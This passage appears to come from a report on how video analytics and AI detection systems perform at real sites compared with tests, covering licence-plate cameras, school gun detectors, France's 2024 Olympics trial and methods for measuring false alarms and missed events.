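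The area under the curve (AUC) does not help either. It is 0.998 for every row because it summarises recall over all possible false positive rates. Rates above 1 per cent make up 99 per cent of that range, and at those rates each camera would raise more than 100 false alarms a week. Two detectors can therefore have the same AUC but very different recall at usable false alarm rates. For example, a second detector whose scores for events were higher on average but twice as spread out could also have an AUC of 0.998, yet it would detect 90 per cent of events at one false alarm a week, compared with 60 per cent for the first.

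A threshold chosen on simulated footage may also be wrong because scores change at the site. Suppose the scores of uneventful clips follow a bell curve, and clutter raises them by half a standard deviation. False alarms then rise from 100 to about 340 a week at the lowest threshold in the table, and from one to about six a week at the threshold meant to give one. The increase is proportionally larger at the stricter threshold because that threshold depends on the few most confusing clips, which a short or tidy simulation is likely to lack.

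An installer can correct the number of false alarms by running the system at the site for a few weeks and adjusting the threshold, since almost every alert will be false. But the installer still won't know how many events the system misses. If real intruders scored one standard deviation lower than the actors did, recall at one false alarm a week would be 23 per cent instead of 60, and the installer couldn't tell from the alert log.

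Customers also differ in what they want. Flock, which supplies licence-plate cameras to American police, sends alerts even when only part of a plate matches. According to remarks quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026), police asked for this because a partial plate is sometimes all they have at first. Partial matching makes the system less likely to miss a wanted car but more likely to flag an innocent driver.

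### Licence plates in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, have published a rare count of correct and false alerts from working cameras. Their Flock cameras read passing plates and raise an alert when one is on a list of vehicles that are stolen or connected to serious crimes. The department checked 1,427 alerts and found that 1,011 (71 per cent) were misreads and 416 were correct matches. Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024.

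The 71 per cent therefore consists entirely of misread plates. The police did not count outdated list entries separately, so some of the 416 correctly read plates may have belonged to cars that were no longer wanted. At most 29 per cent of alerts pointed to a wanted car.

Flock's cameras in Roseville read a 9 as an 8 on one driver's plate at least six times, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). Flock blames the installation. Roseville used older hardware, mounted the cameras higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends, and photographed cars only from behind to avoid recording drivers' faces. If Flock is right, a test with the recommended set-up would not have predicted Roseville's results. The cameras also missed some vehicles, but the published count excludes them, so nobody can calculate recall from it.

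Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* contrasts Roseville's 29 per cent with Flock's claims of 93 to 99 per cent accuracy. Both figures could be true. Roseville has not published how many plates its cameras read, so this example uses invented numbers. If cameras read 10 million plates, 500 of them on wanted cars, and get 93 per cent right, they correctly flag 465 wanted cars and misread about 700,000 other plates. If only one in 700 of those misreads matches a number on the wanted list, that adds 1,000 false alerts, and 68 per cent of all alerts are wrong.

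The accuracy claims may not refer to whole plates. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an article by the public relations firm Red Banyan, says that one of Flock's figures, 96 per cent, is for single characters. At that accuracy, if errors are independent, a system would read all seven characters on a plate correctly only 75 per cent of the time.

In Los Angeles, outdated lists led to false alerts even when cameras read the plates correctly. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers alerts from cameras inside police cars in August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the car turned out not to be stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen car. These figures can't be used to calculate the share of all alerts that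 were false, because the records show no action for most of the plates flagged. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that officers stopped all 161 drivers, but the inspector general's findings don't establish that.

In its response to the inspector general's report, quoted by 404 Media, the police department said that such errors generally happen when another police force or the owner is slow to take a recovered car off the list. Roseville's misreads are technical false alarms and the Los Angeles cases are operational ones, in the terms used for abandoned bags. A test on pictures of plates could reveal technical false alarms but not operational ones, even if the pictures came from the site's own cameras.

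### Guns in American schools

Visible guns in schools are far rarer than stolen cars. The Baltimore Banner reports that most school districts in Central Maryland found fewer than ten guns in a year, and many of those were presumably in bags, where no camera could see them. Baltimore County's schools run Omnilert's gun detection software on more than 7,000 cameras. If all the cameras ran continuously, they would produce 3.7 billion one-minute clips a year. Suppose ten of those clips showed a gun and the software raised a false alarm on one clip in a million. The district would still get about ten false alarms a day, and about 0.3 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

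On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a crisp packet. Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that its reviewers had looked at the image and passed it on because the object closely resembled a gun. The company blamed the light, the colours on the packet and the way the student held it. Police pointed guns at the 16-year-old, handcuffed him and found the packet in his pocket. He and three other students are suing Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that a few weeks after the incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to a second school in the county, where they found no weapon.

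There are also reports of true detections. The trade-press article *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) credits a system in one district with identifying six real firearms. ZeroEyes, another vendor, told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, real and fake combined (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). Neither count comes with the number of false alerts or missed guns, so precision and recall can't be calculated. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapons detection works in schools or elsewhere.

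The number of false alarms also depends on how vendors and districts define an error. ZeroEyes' software flagged a Florida student with a clarinet, and human reviewers passed the alert on. A co-founder of the company said it had made no error, because the student was holding the instrument like a rifle, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The security director of Charles County's schools in Maryland told The Baltimore Banner that the district had seen no false positives with Omnilert, but also described contacting parents when flagged children turned out to have toy weapons.

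The best-documented miss happened at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025, when a student fired ten shots in the cafeteria, killed a classmate and then shot himself. Omnilert's system was running but did not detect the pistol, a district spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Musa of CNN reports that district officials said the student was too far from the cameras, while the company said the gun was not visible. The spokesperson also said the system detected the guns of arriving police officers, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*.

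Omnilert says in WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting* that its software did not malfunction. That may be right by the usual test rules, which count a miss only when the gun appears in the footage. A detector with perfect recall on such footage could still miss most shootings if guns rarely come into view before the first shot. The company has since advised schools to run the software on all eligible cameras. That would improve coverage, but doubling the number of cameras would also roughly double the false alarms.

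### Whether operators can filter the alerts

Vendors reply that false alerts do little harm because a person checks them before anyone acts. Roseville's experience supports this view. A dispatcher there compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the police force that listed the car whether it is still wanted. An officer must then read the physical plate before stopping the car. By the department's own count, none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

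Conditions in Roseville were favourable, though, because there were about 1.4 misreads a day and comparing two short strings of characters is easy. When police skip such checks, the results can be serious. The Institute for Justice (2026), an American advocacy group, describes officers in Arkansas detaining a couple at gunpoint, with their baby in the back seat, after a Flock camera misread their plate. It has found at least 27 such cases nationwide since 2018.

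Checking a possible gun is harder because the reviewer has to decide in seconds. Reviewers at VOLT, which sells a similar service, watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment, according to Education Week (2025). Reviewers are also likely to make some of the same mistakes as the software. Omnilert's spokesperson said the crisp packet looked like a gun to most people even when they knew what it was, but the student, who saw the picture, disagreed.

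A correct check doesn't always stop the response either. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline for the Kenwood alert. The software raised it at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. But the principal, who had also received the alert, reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. Charles County sends its alerts only to its security team, partly to prevent such misunderstandings.

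The number of alerts matters as well. Suppose reviewers for the 200-camera site confirm 95 per cent of real events and reject 99 per cent of false alarms. Precision rises from 0.9 per cent to 47 per cent, but guards still go out on about 200 false calls a week. Overall recall falls from 95 to 90 per cent because the reviewers reject some real events.

Reviewers may not stay that careful if almost every alert is false. A reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right 99 per cent of the time. If fatigue reduced the share of flagged real events that reviewers confirmed from 95 to 60 per cent, overall recall would fall to 57 per cent with no change in the software's test score.

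There is little direct evidence of alarm fatigue in video analytics. The British government's guidance on perimeter cameras warns that operators become complacent, but gives no measurements. IPVM, a trade publication, estimates in *The Ratio of False to Valid Alerts is Key* (2009) that fewer than one in 1,000 abandoned-bag alerts would involve a real bomb, and predicts that operators with other duties would stop using such a system. In 2026, a Pennsylvania high school switched off a weapons detector after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The detector apparently didn't use cameras, but a camera system that raised as many false alarms would give a school the same reason to turn it off.

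## What happened when systems were installed at real sites

France's 2024 trial produced one of the most detailed public records of video analytics at working sites. A law of May 2023 let police forces, fire services and two transport operators' security teams use the software at large sports and cultural events, including the Paris Olympics and Paralympics. The software could look for eight types of event: intrusion into a restricted area, movement in the wrong direction, excessive crowd density, sudden crowd movement, abandoned objects, weapons, fire, and a person on the ground after a fall. The law banned facial recognition and required an evaluation, published as the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee included independent members, such as parliamentarians and computer scientists, and representatives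 of the organisations that used the software. Both groups approved the report's findings on technical performance.

Four organisations took part: the Paris police, the SNCF (the national railway), the RATP (which runs the Paris metro) and the city of Cannes. They used about 800 cameras in some 70 places. The Senate report *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025) put the total cost at about €0.9 million.

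### The laboratory tests

Before awarding the contracts, the interior ministry had LNE, France's national testing laboratory, test five companies' products. LNE ran two rounds of tests on sets of images that the ministry had designed for the purpose. The Comité d'évaluation doesn't describe how the ministry made these images. Some of the events shown, such as fires and drawn weapons, were probably staged. The law required representative test data and a test phase in conditions similar to real use.

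The committee found that results at real sites generally differed from those in the laboratory. All the causes it lists would make the field results worse. But it doesn't give the laboratory scores, so the trial can't be used to calculate the size of the drop or to test the level claim.

It can't test the ranking claim either, because no site ran two products side by side. The ministry divided the contract into three regional lots and one for public transport, and no company could come first in more than one region. Wintics came first for the Paris region and for transport, so the Paris police, the SNCF and the RATP all used its software. Only Cannes used software from Videtics, which came first for the south-east. Cannes had the worst early results, but it had different cameras and less time to set them up than the transport operators had before the Olympics.

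Measured accuracy had only a modest influence on which companies won. Price counted for 40 per cent of the total mark and technical quality 60 per cent. Laboratory performance made up just under 37 per cent of the technical mark, or about 22 per cent of the total, so a cheaper product could have beaten a more accurate one.

### Setting up the cameras

For each camera, staff chose which events to look for, drew the detection zones and set thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre that triggers a density alert. They then ran the software on live video without acting on its alerts, and adjusted the settings. An interior ministry official had to be present throughout, which limited the time available.

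The SNCF initially spent nearly two weeks preparing for events that lasted one to three days. The RATP spent ten days preparing for the Olympics and none for the Paralympics, by which time it already had settings from the Olympics. Cannes had four days before its film festival.

The transport operators had an advantage because they each used existing fixed cameras, up to 300 at a time. The RATP's cameras hang no more than about 2.7 metres above the ground, so people appear fairly large. The Paris police mostly put up temporary cameras on roofs, balconies or masts, and many of these sent images over the mobile network. Cannes used 17 cameras from a network of nearly 1,000, most of which can turn and so couldn't keep a detection zone in place.

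### How many alerts were correct

The table gives the counts that the Comité d'évaluation published, with precision calculated from them. The SNCF figures cover six events over 56 days.

| User and period | Type of event | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 79% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% |
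| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 660 | 233 | 74% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 206 | 423 | 33% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 359 | 42 | 90% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The two transport operators had similar precision for intrusion, and both had far lower precision for abandoned objects. Since they used the same software, the difference between event types probably isn't specific to one network. The figures for fire and crowd movement are based on too few alerts to be reliable. The police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

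One of the committee's figures must be wrong. The committee states that more than 80 per cent of the SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were true. But only 102 of the 270 alerts for abandoned objects were true, and there were only five alerts for crowd density, all true. To reach 80 per cent, the SNCF would have needed about 684 true intrusion alerts during the Olympics alone, more than the 660 it counted over all six events.

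The RATP had a manageable number of false alerts. It recorded 516 over 20 days, or about one per camera every 12 days if 300 cameras ran each day. At the Cannes festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days. That is about 168 per camera per day, nearly 500 times the RATP's rate for true and false alerts combined. One police officer was on duty at a time, and an alarm arrived every 30 seconds on average, day and night. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, and none of those required anyone to go to the scene. Cannes didn't publish how many alarms were true or false, so the system's precision can't be calculated.

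### True alerts that were of no use

Most of the true alerts were operational false alarms or concerned situations that on-site staff were already handling. During the Olympics, the staff watching the RATP's system passed only 14 of its 1,569 true alerts to the security control room: 11 intrusions, two abandoned objects and one case of crowd density. Many alerts at the sites were for maintenance workers or security guards who were allowed to be there. At the Cannes festival, every person detected in a restricted area was a member of the venue's security staff.

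At the RATP, staff passed about 0.7 per cent of intrusion alerts to the control room, compared with 1 per cent of abandoned-object alerts. By this measure, intrusion detection was no more useful than abandoned-object detection. The measure understates how useful the alerts were, because the stations were full of security teams during the Games and staff often had no need to pass on a true alert.

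The frequent presence of authorised staff also raised the measured precision. If the only people on the tracks had been the 11 whose cases went to the control room, and the software had made the same 324 errors, precision would have been 3 per cent instead of 79. Precision should therefore be much lower at a site where nobody is allowed into the restricted area than it was at the RATP, even if the software works equally well there.

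Repeated alerts may also distort the figures. The RATP's system could raise a new alert for the same camera, zone and type of event after 30 seconds, so a worker who stayed on the track for ten minutes could add about 20 true alerts to the count. A badly placed bench could add as many false alerts in the same time.

The SNCF examined its 270 abandoned-object alerts from the Olympics in more detail:

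| What triggered the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Station furniture | 94 |
| Reflections, puddles or light | 35 |
| Other errors | 39 |
| Cleaning or maintenance equipment, correctly detected | 81 |
| Objects worth checking | 21 |

Only 8 per cent of the alerts merited an operator's attention. Buckets, brooms and similar equipment triggered 81 operational false alarms, in addition to the 168 errors.

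Operators may have misjudged some alerts because the software showed the camera and the type of event but did not mark the person or object that had triggered the alert. An operator who overlooked someone in a dark corner, for example, could have recorded a correct alert as false. The RATP would have liked the software to mark the trigger, but the SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without a hint.

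### Why the field was harder than the laboratory

The position of the camera had a large effect. According to the Comité d'évaluation, detection depends on how large people appear in the training images, and cameras closer to the scene produced fewer false alerts. The police had trouble counting people in dense crowds because their cameras were too high. Cameras very close to a crowd also did worse because they didn't show whole bodies. Owners often mount outdoor cameras high to protect them from theft and damage, which may make the software perform worse. Results were better in station and metro corridors than in open spaces, and the committee thinks camera position may also be the reason for this.

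Perspective caused many false intrusion alerts. Staff draw a detection zone on a flat picture, but the scene has depth. When someone stands on a platform between the camera and the track, their head and chest can cover part of the track in the picture, and the software may wrongly detect them on the rails. The SNCF also had false alerts for passengers getting on and off trains, because the outline of a train was difficult to separate from the track zone around it.

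Weather and light changed after set-up. Staff had adjusted the cameras in fine weather before the Olympics, and heavy rain at the start of the Games made some types of detection so unreliable that staff switched certain cameras off for a time. The software also flagged puddles as abandoned objects. The set-up footage was real and came from the same cameras only weeks earlier, yet it predicted performance in the rain poorly. A test on real footage can therefore mislead in much the same way as a simulated one if it covers too few conditions.

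Performance was also much worse at night, even with infrared equipment. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue, the police used the software to watch a large uninhabited area across the river. Committee members saw many false alerts there caused by animals, insects and branches moving in the wind.

The sites also changed. At the Gare du Nord in Paris, staff brought in extra furniture for the Games after the set-up phase, and the software reported some of it as abandoned. It also sometimes classified people sitting still, including homeless people, as objects. A test in which every person walks or stands would not have exposed that error.

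Technical faults caused further problems. Some mobile connections were too slow to deliver enough frames per second. In Cannes, when the video skipped as a vehicle moved slowly or turned round, the software could not tell whether the vehicle was going the wrong way. Knocks, vandalism and maintenance work could leave a camera pointing away from its detection zone, as had happened to the tunnel cameras Lee and Shin studied.

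A simulated test could have predicted some of these errors. A rendered platform, seen from the real camera position, would have shown that people standing near the edge overlap the track in the image, and a tester could have redrawn the zone before the trial. But the rendering would probably not have included furniture the station had yet to install, or puddles in the right places.

### Better results without a new model

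The software did not learn from the footage at the sites, because the ministry had ruled out self-learning systems when it invited bids. The Comité d'évaluation therefore attributes the improvement during the trial to better settings, more experienced operators and closer cooperation with the suppliers. That explanation is largely convincing, but retraining may account for part of the gain. The companies used early feedback to retrain their models, and the system used at the Olympics included some of these updates.

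The share of the SNCF's alerts that were true rose from 34 per cent (225 of 662) during 23 days of set-up before the Games to at least 56 per cent in live use. Dumont and de La Gontrie add that set-up work in April 2024 reduced both the number of alerts and the share that were false. To make that comparison, the SNCF had to correct for the alerts from one vandalised camera.

After the festival, Cannes chose fixed cameras that were not too high and raised the alert thresholds. Officers said alerts at later events were fewer and more sensible, but the city published no counts.

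Weapon detection improved too. At the festival, the software had raised alerts for outstretched arms and for someone scratching their nose, and had missed some police officers' weapons, especially those held close to the body. At the Christmas market, it detected the guns of patrolling soldiers. It also flagged a blunt sword that someone had won at a fairground stall. This was the only alert in Cannes that led to officers being sent to the scene. Bag straps and pushchairs still caused false alerts.

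A wrong setting can also make good software useless. At a marathon in Cannes, the software's permitted direction of movement was set backwards, and the supplier did not correct it until after the race.

A buyer who installed the SNCF's software with only four days of preparation could therefore get results more like those of the Cannes festival. The RATP's experience suggests that the preparation doesn't always have to be repeated. The RATP did no new set-up before the Paralympics, when it used 558 cameras, and the committee reports results similar to those from the Olympics.

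The published figures show only that a larger share of alerts was correct. Higher thresholds may also have made the systems miss more events.

### Missed events

The trial produced very little evidence about recall, because the four organisations rarely had anyone check the video independently of the software. Dumont and de La Gontrie report that the SNCF had designed a measure of recall but never used it, because it would have required staged events or a comparison with known incidents. The SNCF blamed the conditions of the trial and the lack of time. The Comité d'évaluation had wanted staff to abandon objects or enter restricted areas on purpose to test whether the software detected these events.

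The SNCF checked its incident reports afterwards and found no incident that matched the type of event, the camera and the period for which the software was running. On 30 July 2024, for example, there were crowd problems at the Gare de Lyon, but none of the cameras set up to detect crowding covered them. This check couldn't reveal missed events that nobody had reported.

Recall can be calculated only for Vaires-sur-Marne. During a visit, the committee learned that the software had detected two police patrols in the restricted area, and asked whether there had been others. The police checked and found there had been only two that day. Recall was therefore 2 out of 2, but a system that detects only 22 per cent of patrols would detect both about one time in 20.

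For some types of event, the settings made alerts very unlikely. The RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movement so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. Several users set a high threshold for crowd density, for example more than five people per square metre in a group of more than ten. The SNCF reported 100 per cent precision for density during the Olympics, but this was based on only five alerts. Without a record of what happened in view of the cameras, a lack of alerts could mean that no event occurred or that the software missed one.

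### Which types of event worked

Some types of event clearly worked better than others. The table sets the Comité d'évaluation's verdicts beside the ministry's original requirements for bidders.

| Type of event | In the call for bids | Performance at real sites |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Compulsory | Satisfactory |
| Crowd density | Compulsory | Satisfactory |
| Wrong direction | Not listed | Satisfactory |
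| Crowd movement | Compulsory | Uncertain |
| Abandoned objects | Optional | Uneven |
| Weapons | Optional | Uneven |
| Fire | Optional | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground | Optional | Very unsatisfactory |

Without laboratory scores for each event type, this pattern in field performance can't show how well laboratory results transfer to real sites. Still, expectations before the trial predicted its results fairly well. Two of the three compulsory event types proved satisfactory, but none of the four optional ones did. The ministry had made weapon detection optional because it knew the technology was weak, and Wintics had not developed it for the same reason. Wintics also says its problems detecting people on the ground were known when the ministry awarded the contract. As with certificates, evidence that a product is weak may predict field performance more reliably than evidence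 that it is good.

Detection of intrusion and wrong-way movement probably worked because, once the detector has found a person or vehicle, the software only has to compare its position or direction with a zone or an arrow. Errors in drawing the zone can be corrected at the site. Measuring crowd density also requires little interpretation, since the software mainly has to count people, although it has more trouble when they block one another from view.

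Abandoned objects are much harder to detect because the software has to recognise an object of almost any shape, decide that it doesn't belong there and work out whether its owner is nearby. The software sometimes missed an owner who was sitting down, wore clothes the colour of the floor or stood behind the luggage. It also failed to report abandoned bags when a stranger approached, because it couldn't tell the stranger from the owner. It detected luggage most reliably when the area around the bag was empty. A staged test in which an actor drops a bag in a cleared hall creates those conditions, so it could greatly overstate performance in a busy station.

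Look-alikes caused errors in both fire and fall detection. Both products mistook car lights, emergency beacons, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise or sunset for fires. During set-up, the Paris police found that the software confused a person on the ground with any object of similar size in the street, and they did not use this function in live operation. In Cannes, the software once mistook the pavement for a fallen person. It also had difficulty distinguishing people who had fallen from those who had chosen to sit or lie down, which was also a problem in the staged fall datasets.

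Crowd movement was hard to define as well as to detect. The software sometimes raised alerts for groups walking in the same direction without hurrying. Users set strict thresholds to avoid such alerts, which left too few detections to judge how well the software performed.

### Other trials and France's decision

Reports from other countries describe similar problems but in less detail. A French interior ministry note in *Comparaison européenne et internationale sur les traitements algorithmiques en matière de vidéoprotection*, an annex to the committee's report, describes a trial at Willesden Green Underground station in London from October 2022 to September 2023. The system looked for crowd movements and for criminal or antisocial behaviour. It struggled to detect assaults, and several times raised an alert because a passenger had lifted an arm, much like the false weapon alerts in Cannes.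 Police also showed weapons to the cameras outside opening hours so that the software could learn to recognise them. Such footage would match the station's cameras and lighting, but not its crowds or the behaviour of a real attacker. The note doesn't say how many alerts or missed events there were, so it can't show how common these errors were.

The same note mentions German trials in Mannheim and Hamburg that looked for behaviour typical of crime, but gives no accuracy figures. Elsewhere in the annex, committee member Caroline Lequesne describes mixed evidence from Belgium. One report she quotes says that alarms, many of them false, overwhelmed police in Brussels, while press articles say such systems saved staff time.

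In France, the software led to one intervention by the Paris police, seven by the SNCF and a small number by the RATP. The RATP's own count of 62 covers all cases sent to the security control room, according to the Comité d'évaluation, and only some of these led to an intervention. The exceptional police presence during the Games left little for the software to add. Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and noted that all four users wanted to continue.

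The French parliament also preferred a longer trial to a permanent system. The original authorisation ran until 31 March 2025. Shortly before then, both chambers voted to extend the trial to 1 March 2027, according to *Bilan des jeux olympiques et paralympiques dans le domaine de la sécurité* (Martineau and Peu, 2025), a National Assembly report that supported the extension. The bill had not yet become law when the report came out.

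## Evaluation designs that test transfer

The French trial would have shown much more about transfer if its organisers had published the laboratory scores, tested rival products on the same cameras and looked for events the software had missed. Six evaluation designs can provide evidence about transfer.

| Design | What it estimates | Assumption it tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test on a site and its simulated copy | The gap between simulated and real scores for the same events | Simulated images resemble the site's | Building the copy |
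| Held-out sites and cameras | Performance in places new to the maker, and how much places differ | The product and its set-up work in new places | Access to several sites |
| Shadow operation | Precision and false alarm rate | The test's uneventful footage resembles the site's | Reviewing every alert |
| Sampling alert-free footage | The number of missed events | The test includes the kinds of event that happen at the site | Watching hours of uneventful video |
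| Seeded tests | Recall for acted events | The installed cameras, network and settings work as well as those in the test | Actors and staff time |
| Forecast study | The error of forecasts based on test scores | The whole inference from test to field | Many installations |

### From stored footage to a working site

Testers of biometric systems, such as face and fingerprint recognition, have a standard sequence for moving from the laboratory to the field. NIST's slides *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting* list three types of evaluation: technology, scenario and operational. In a technology evaluation, testers run algorithms on stored samples (ISO/IEC, 2007). In a scenario evaluation, sensors and algorithms process samples from live test subjects. An operational evaluation takes place where the system is in use and has a separate standard (ISO/IEC, 2012).

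A test on simulated footage is a technology evaluation. In a scenario evaluation of an intrusion detector, testers install the whole system in a test yard and have people climb the fence. Each stage, from stored footage to test yard to real site, costs more than the last, so it makes sense to drop weak products early. Comparing the stages can also help locate a problem. If a product detects climbers in stored footage but misses them in the yard, the likely cause is the camera, the network or the settings. If it works in the yard but not at a real site, the cause is more likely to be clutter, bystanders or the way real intruders behave.

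The first stage is awkward for analytics that run inside a camera, because the tester has to point the camera at a monitor. Bosch's *How to benchmark Video Analytics* (2023) warns that the screen can flicker or reflect light. Calibration is also less accurate, because it has to account for both the camera that made the recording and the one filming the monitor. A poor score may therefore result from the test setup rather than the analytics.

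The biometric framework's general principles don't cover people who deliberately try to defeat the system, according to the NIST slides. A burglar may well try, so a test of video analytics should include actors told to get past the camera by any method they like.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester films events at the site, rebuilds each one in a simulated copy, and runs the same software with the same settings on both versions. This invented example has 100 acted climbs:

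| | Detected in the copy | Missed in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in real footage | 78 | 4 |
| Missed in real footage | 12 | 6 |

Recall is 0.90 on the copy and 0.82 on the real footage, a gap of 8 points. If b and c are the numbers of climbs detected in only one version, and n is the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(16 − 0.64) / 100 = 0.039.

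Pairing gives a 95 per cent interval for the gap of 0.3 to 15.7 points, whereas two unrelated sets of 100 climbs would give an interval of −1.6 to 17.6. Pairing also lets the tester identify the 16 climbs to examine to find out what the simulation got wrong.

Fokkinga and colleagues found that average precision on their driving scenes differed significantly between real and simulated frames in 5 of 10 comparisons when they treated the frames as unrelated. When they compared matching frames, it differed significantly in 8 of the 10.

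Statistical significance is a poor criterion for accepting a copy, because a large test can detect a difference too small to matter and a small test can miss a serious one. The tester should decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, and accept the copy only if the whole interval is within that limit. With a limit of 10 points, the copy in the example would fail because its interval extends beyond 10, even though the measured gap is only 8.

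Building a simulated copy of a real scene may not take much work. Fokkinga and colleagues say their simulated junction took relatively little effort because a program placed the vehicles. When exact pairs of real and simulated images would take too much work, a tester can compare similar image patches, as Elmquist and colleagues did with cones. They summarise the result as the average distance between the real and simulated distributions of box accuracy, which is in the same units as the accuracy itself.

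The main weakness of a paired test is that it covers only the events and conditions that the tester filmed. A simulated copy that matches footage from a dry week in June may not match footage from November. The result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested.

### Held-out sites and cameras

Makers of i-LIDS products could tune them to the camera views in the official test. To prevent this, a tester can set aside whole sites before the maker sees any footage from them. An installer then sets up the product at each site with the time and information that an ordinary customer's installer would have. The tester can also hold out a few cameras at sites the maker has already seen, which helps show whether a drop in performance comes from a new viewpoint or a new kind of place.

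Products built on large general models need this test too. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that even these models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, especially in specialised fields.

The average over the held-out sites can give a buyer too much confidence. Suppose recall at eight sites is 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.83, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.53. The average is 0.78, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.67 to 0.88. But a buyer with one site needs to know the likely recall at that site, not the average over all sites. If s is the standard deviation between sites (here 0.127) and k is the number of sites, the range for a ninth site is

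average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where t is 2.36 for eight sites. This gives a range from 0.46 to the maximum of 1. Testing more events at the same eight sites would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between sites.

Sites that volunteer for a test may be tidier or better lit than most. A held-out site also loses its value once the maker has studied the results and adjusted the product, so a testing body has to keep finding new ones.

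### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the software runs on live feeds and records its alerts, but nobody responds to them. At least two reviewers then judge every alert by a written rule, and a third settles disagreements. The reviewers should record both whether the defined event happened and whether the alert would have been useful, so that the tester can count technical and operational false alarms separately.

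False alarms come in clusters, so even a large number of them can leave the false alarm rate uncertain. Suppose a two-week run produces 70 false alarms, or 5 a day. If they were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be 3.9 to 6.3 a day. But if 40 of them came on one wet day and the rest were spread evenly, a calculation that treats each day as one observation gives an interval from zero to about 11. A longer run would give a more reliable estimate, because this one effectively sampled wet weather only once.

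Shadow operation can't measure how tired or sceptical operators will become when the alerts are live. It also provides no information about events that triggered no alert. The slides from NIST describe the same problem in biometrics. A working system can report how many people it rejected, but testers need extra observation to find out how many of those rejections were wrong.

### Estimating missed events

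To find missed events, the tester divides the alert-free footage into blocks of, say, ten minutes, picks blocks at random and has people watch them. An event belongs to the block in which it starts, so nobody counts it twice. If there are H hours of alert-free footage and reviewers find m missed events in h sampled hours, the estimated total is

M = m × H / h.

Twenty cameras running 18 hours a day for four weeks record about 10,000 hours. Suppose the system correctly reports 60 abandoned bags in that time, and reviewers find 3 more in a random 200 hours of alert-free footage. The sample is about one-fiftieth of the footage, so the estimated number of missed bags is 3 × 50 = 150, and the estimated recall is 60/210, or about 0.29.

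This estimate is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.62 to 8.77, so the number of missed bags could be between 31 and 438, and recall between 0.12 and 0.66.

Finding no missed events is hardly more informative. If reviewers watch a share f of the footage, the chance that they find none of M missed events is (1 − f)^M. If they watch 200 hours, or 2 per cent of the footage, they still have a 5 per cent chance of finding none when the system has missed 148 bags. Recall could therefore be as low as 0.29 even if they find no missed bags. To show that the system missed no more than 15 bags, for a recall of at least 0.80, they would have to watch about 1,700 hours without finding a missed bag.

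Reviewers can use their time better if the software also logs detections that fell below its alert threshold. They can watch a large share of the hours with such detections and a small share of the rest, then apply the formula to each group and add the results. This gives a better estimate of how many events the software nearly reported. It does little to improve the estimate of events the software didn't respond to at all, which may be the most worrying.

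A check that takes less work is to compare the system's alerts with records made without the software. If station staff logged 40 unattended bags in view of the cameras and the system raised an alert for 30 of them, recall for logged bags is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.86. Recall for all unattended bags is probably lower, because the bags that staff notice are likely to be easier for the software to detect too.

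Reviewers also overlook events. The tester can measure this by slipping some clips of known events into the sample. If reviewers find 90 per cent of these events, the tester should divide the estimated number of missed events by 0.9.

### Seeded tests

Real events are too rare at most sites to measure recall within a reasonable time. Bosch writes that a single intruder in three months is already a lot. At that rate, a site would need 15 years to record 60 intrusions. A seeded test avoids this wait by having people act out planned events at the working site, as the French evaluation committee had wanted. The tester chooses times, cameras and types of behaviour at random from a list, and warns the security staff so that nobody responds to the events as real.

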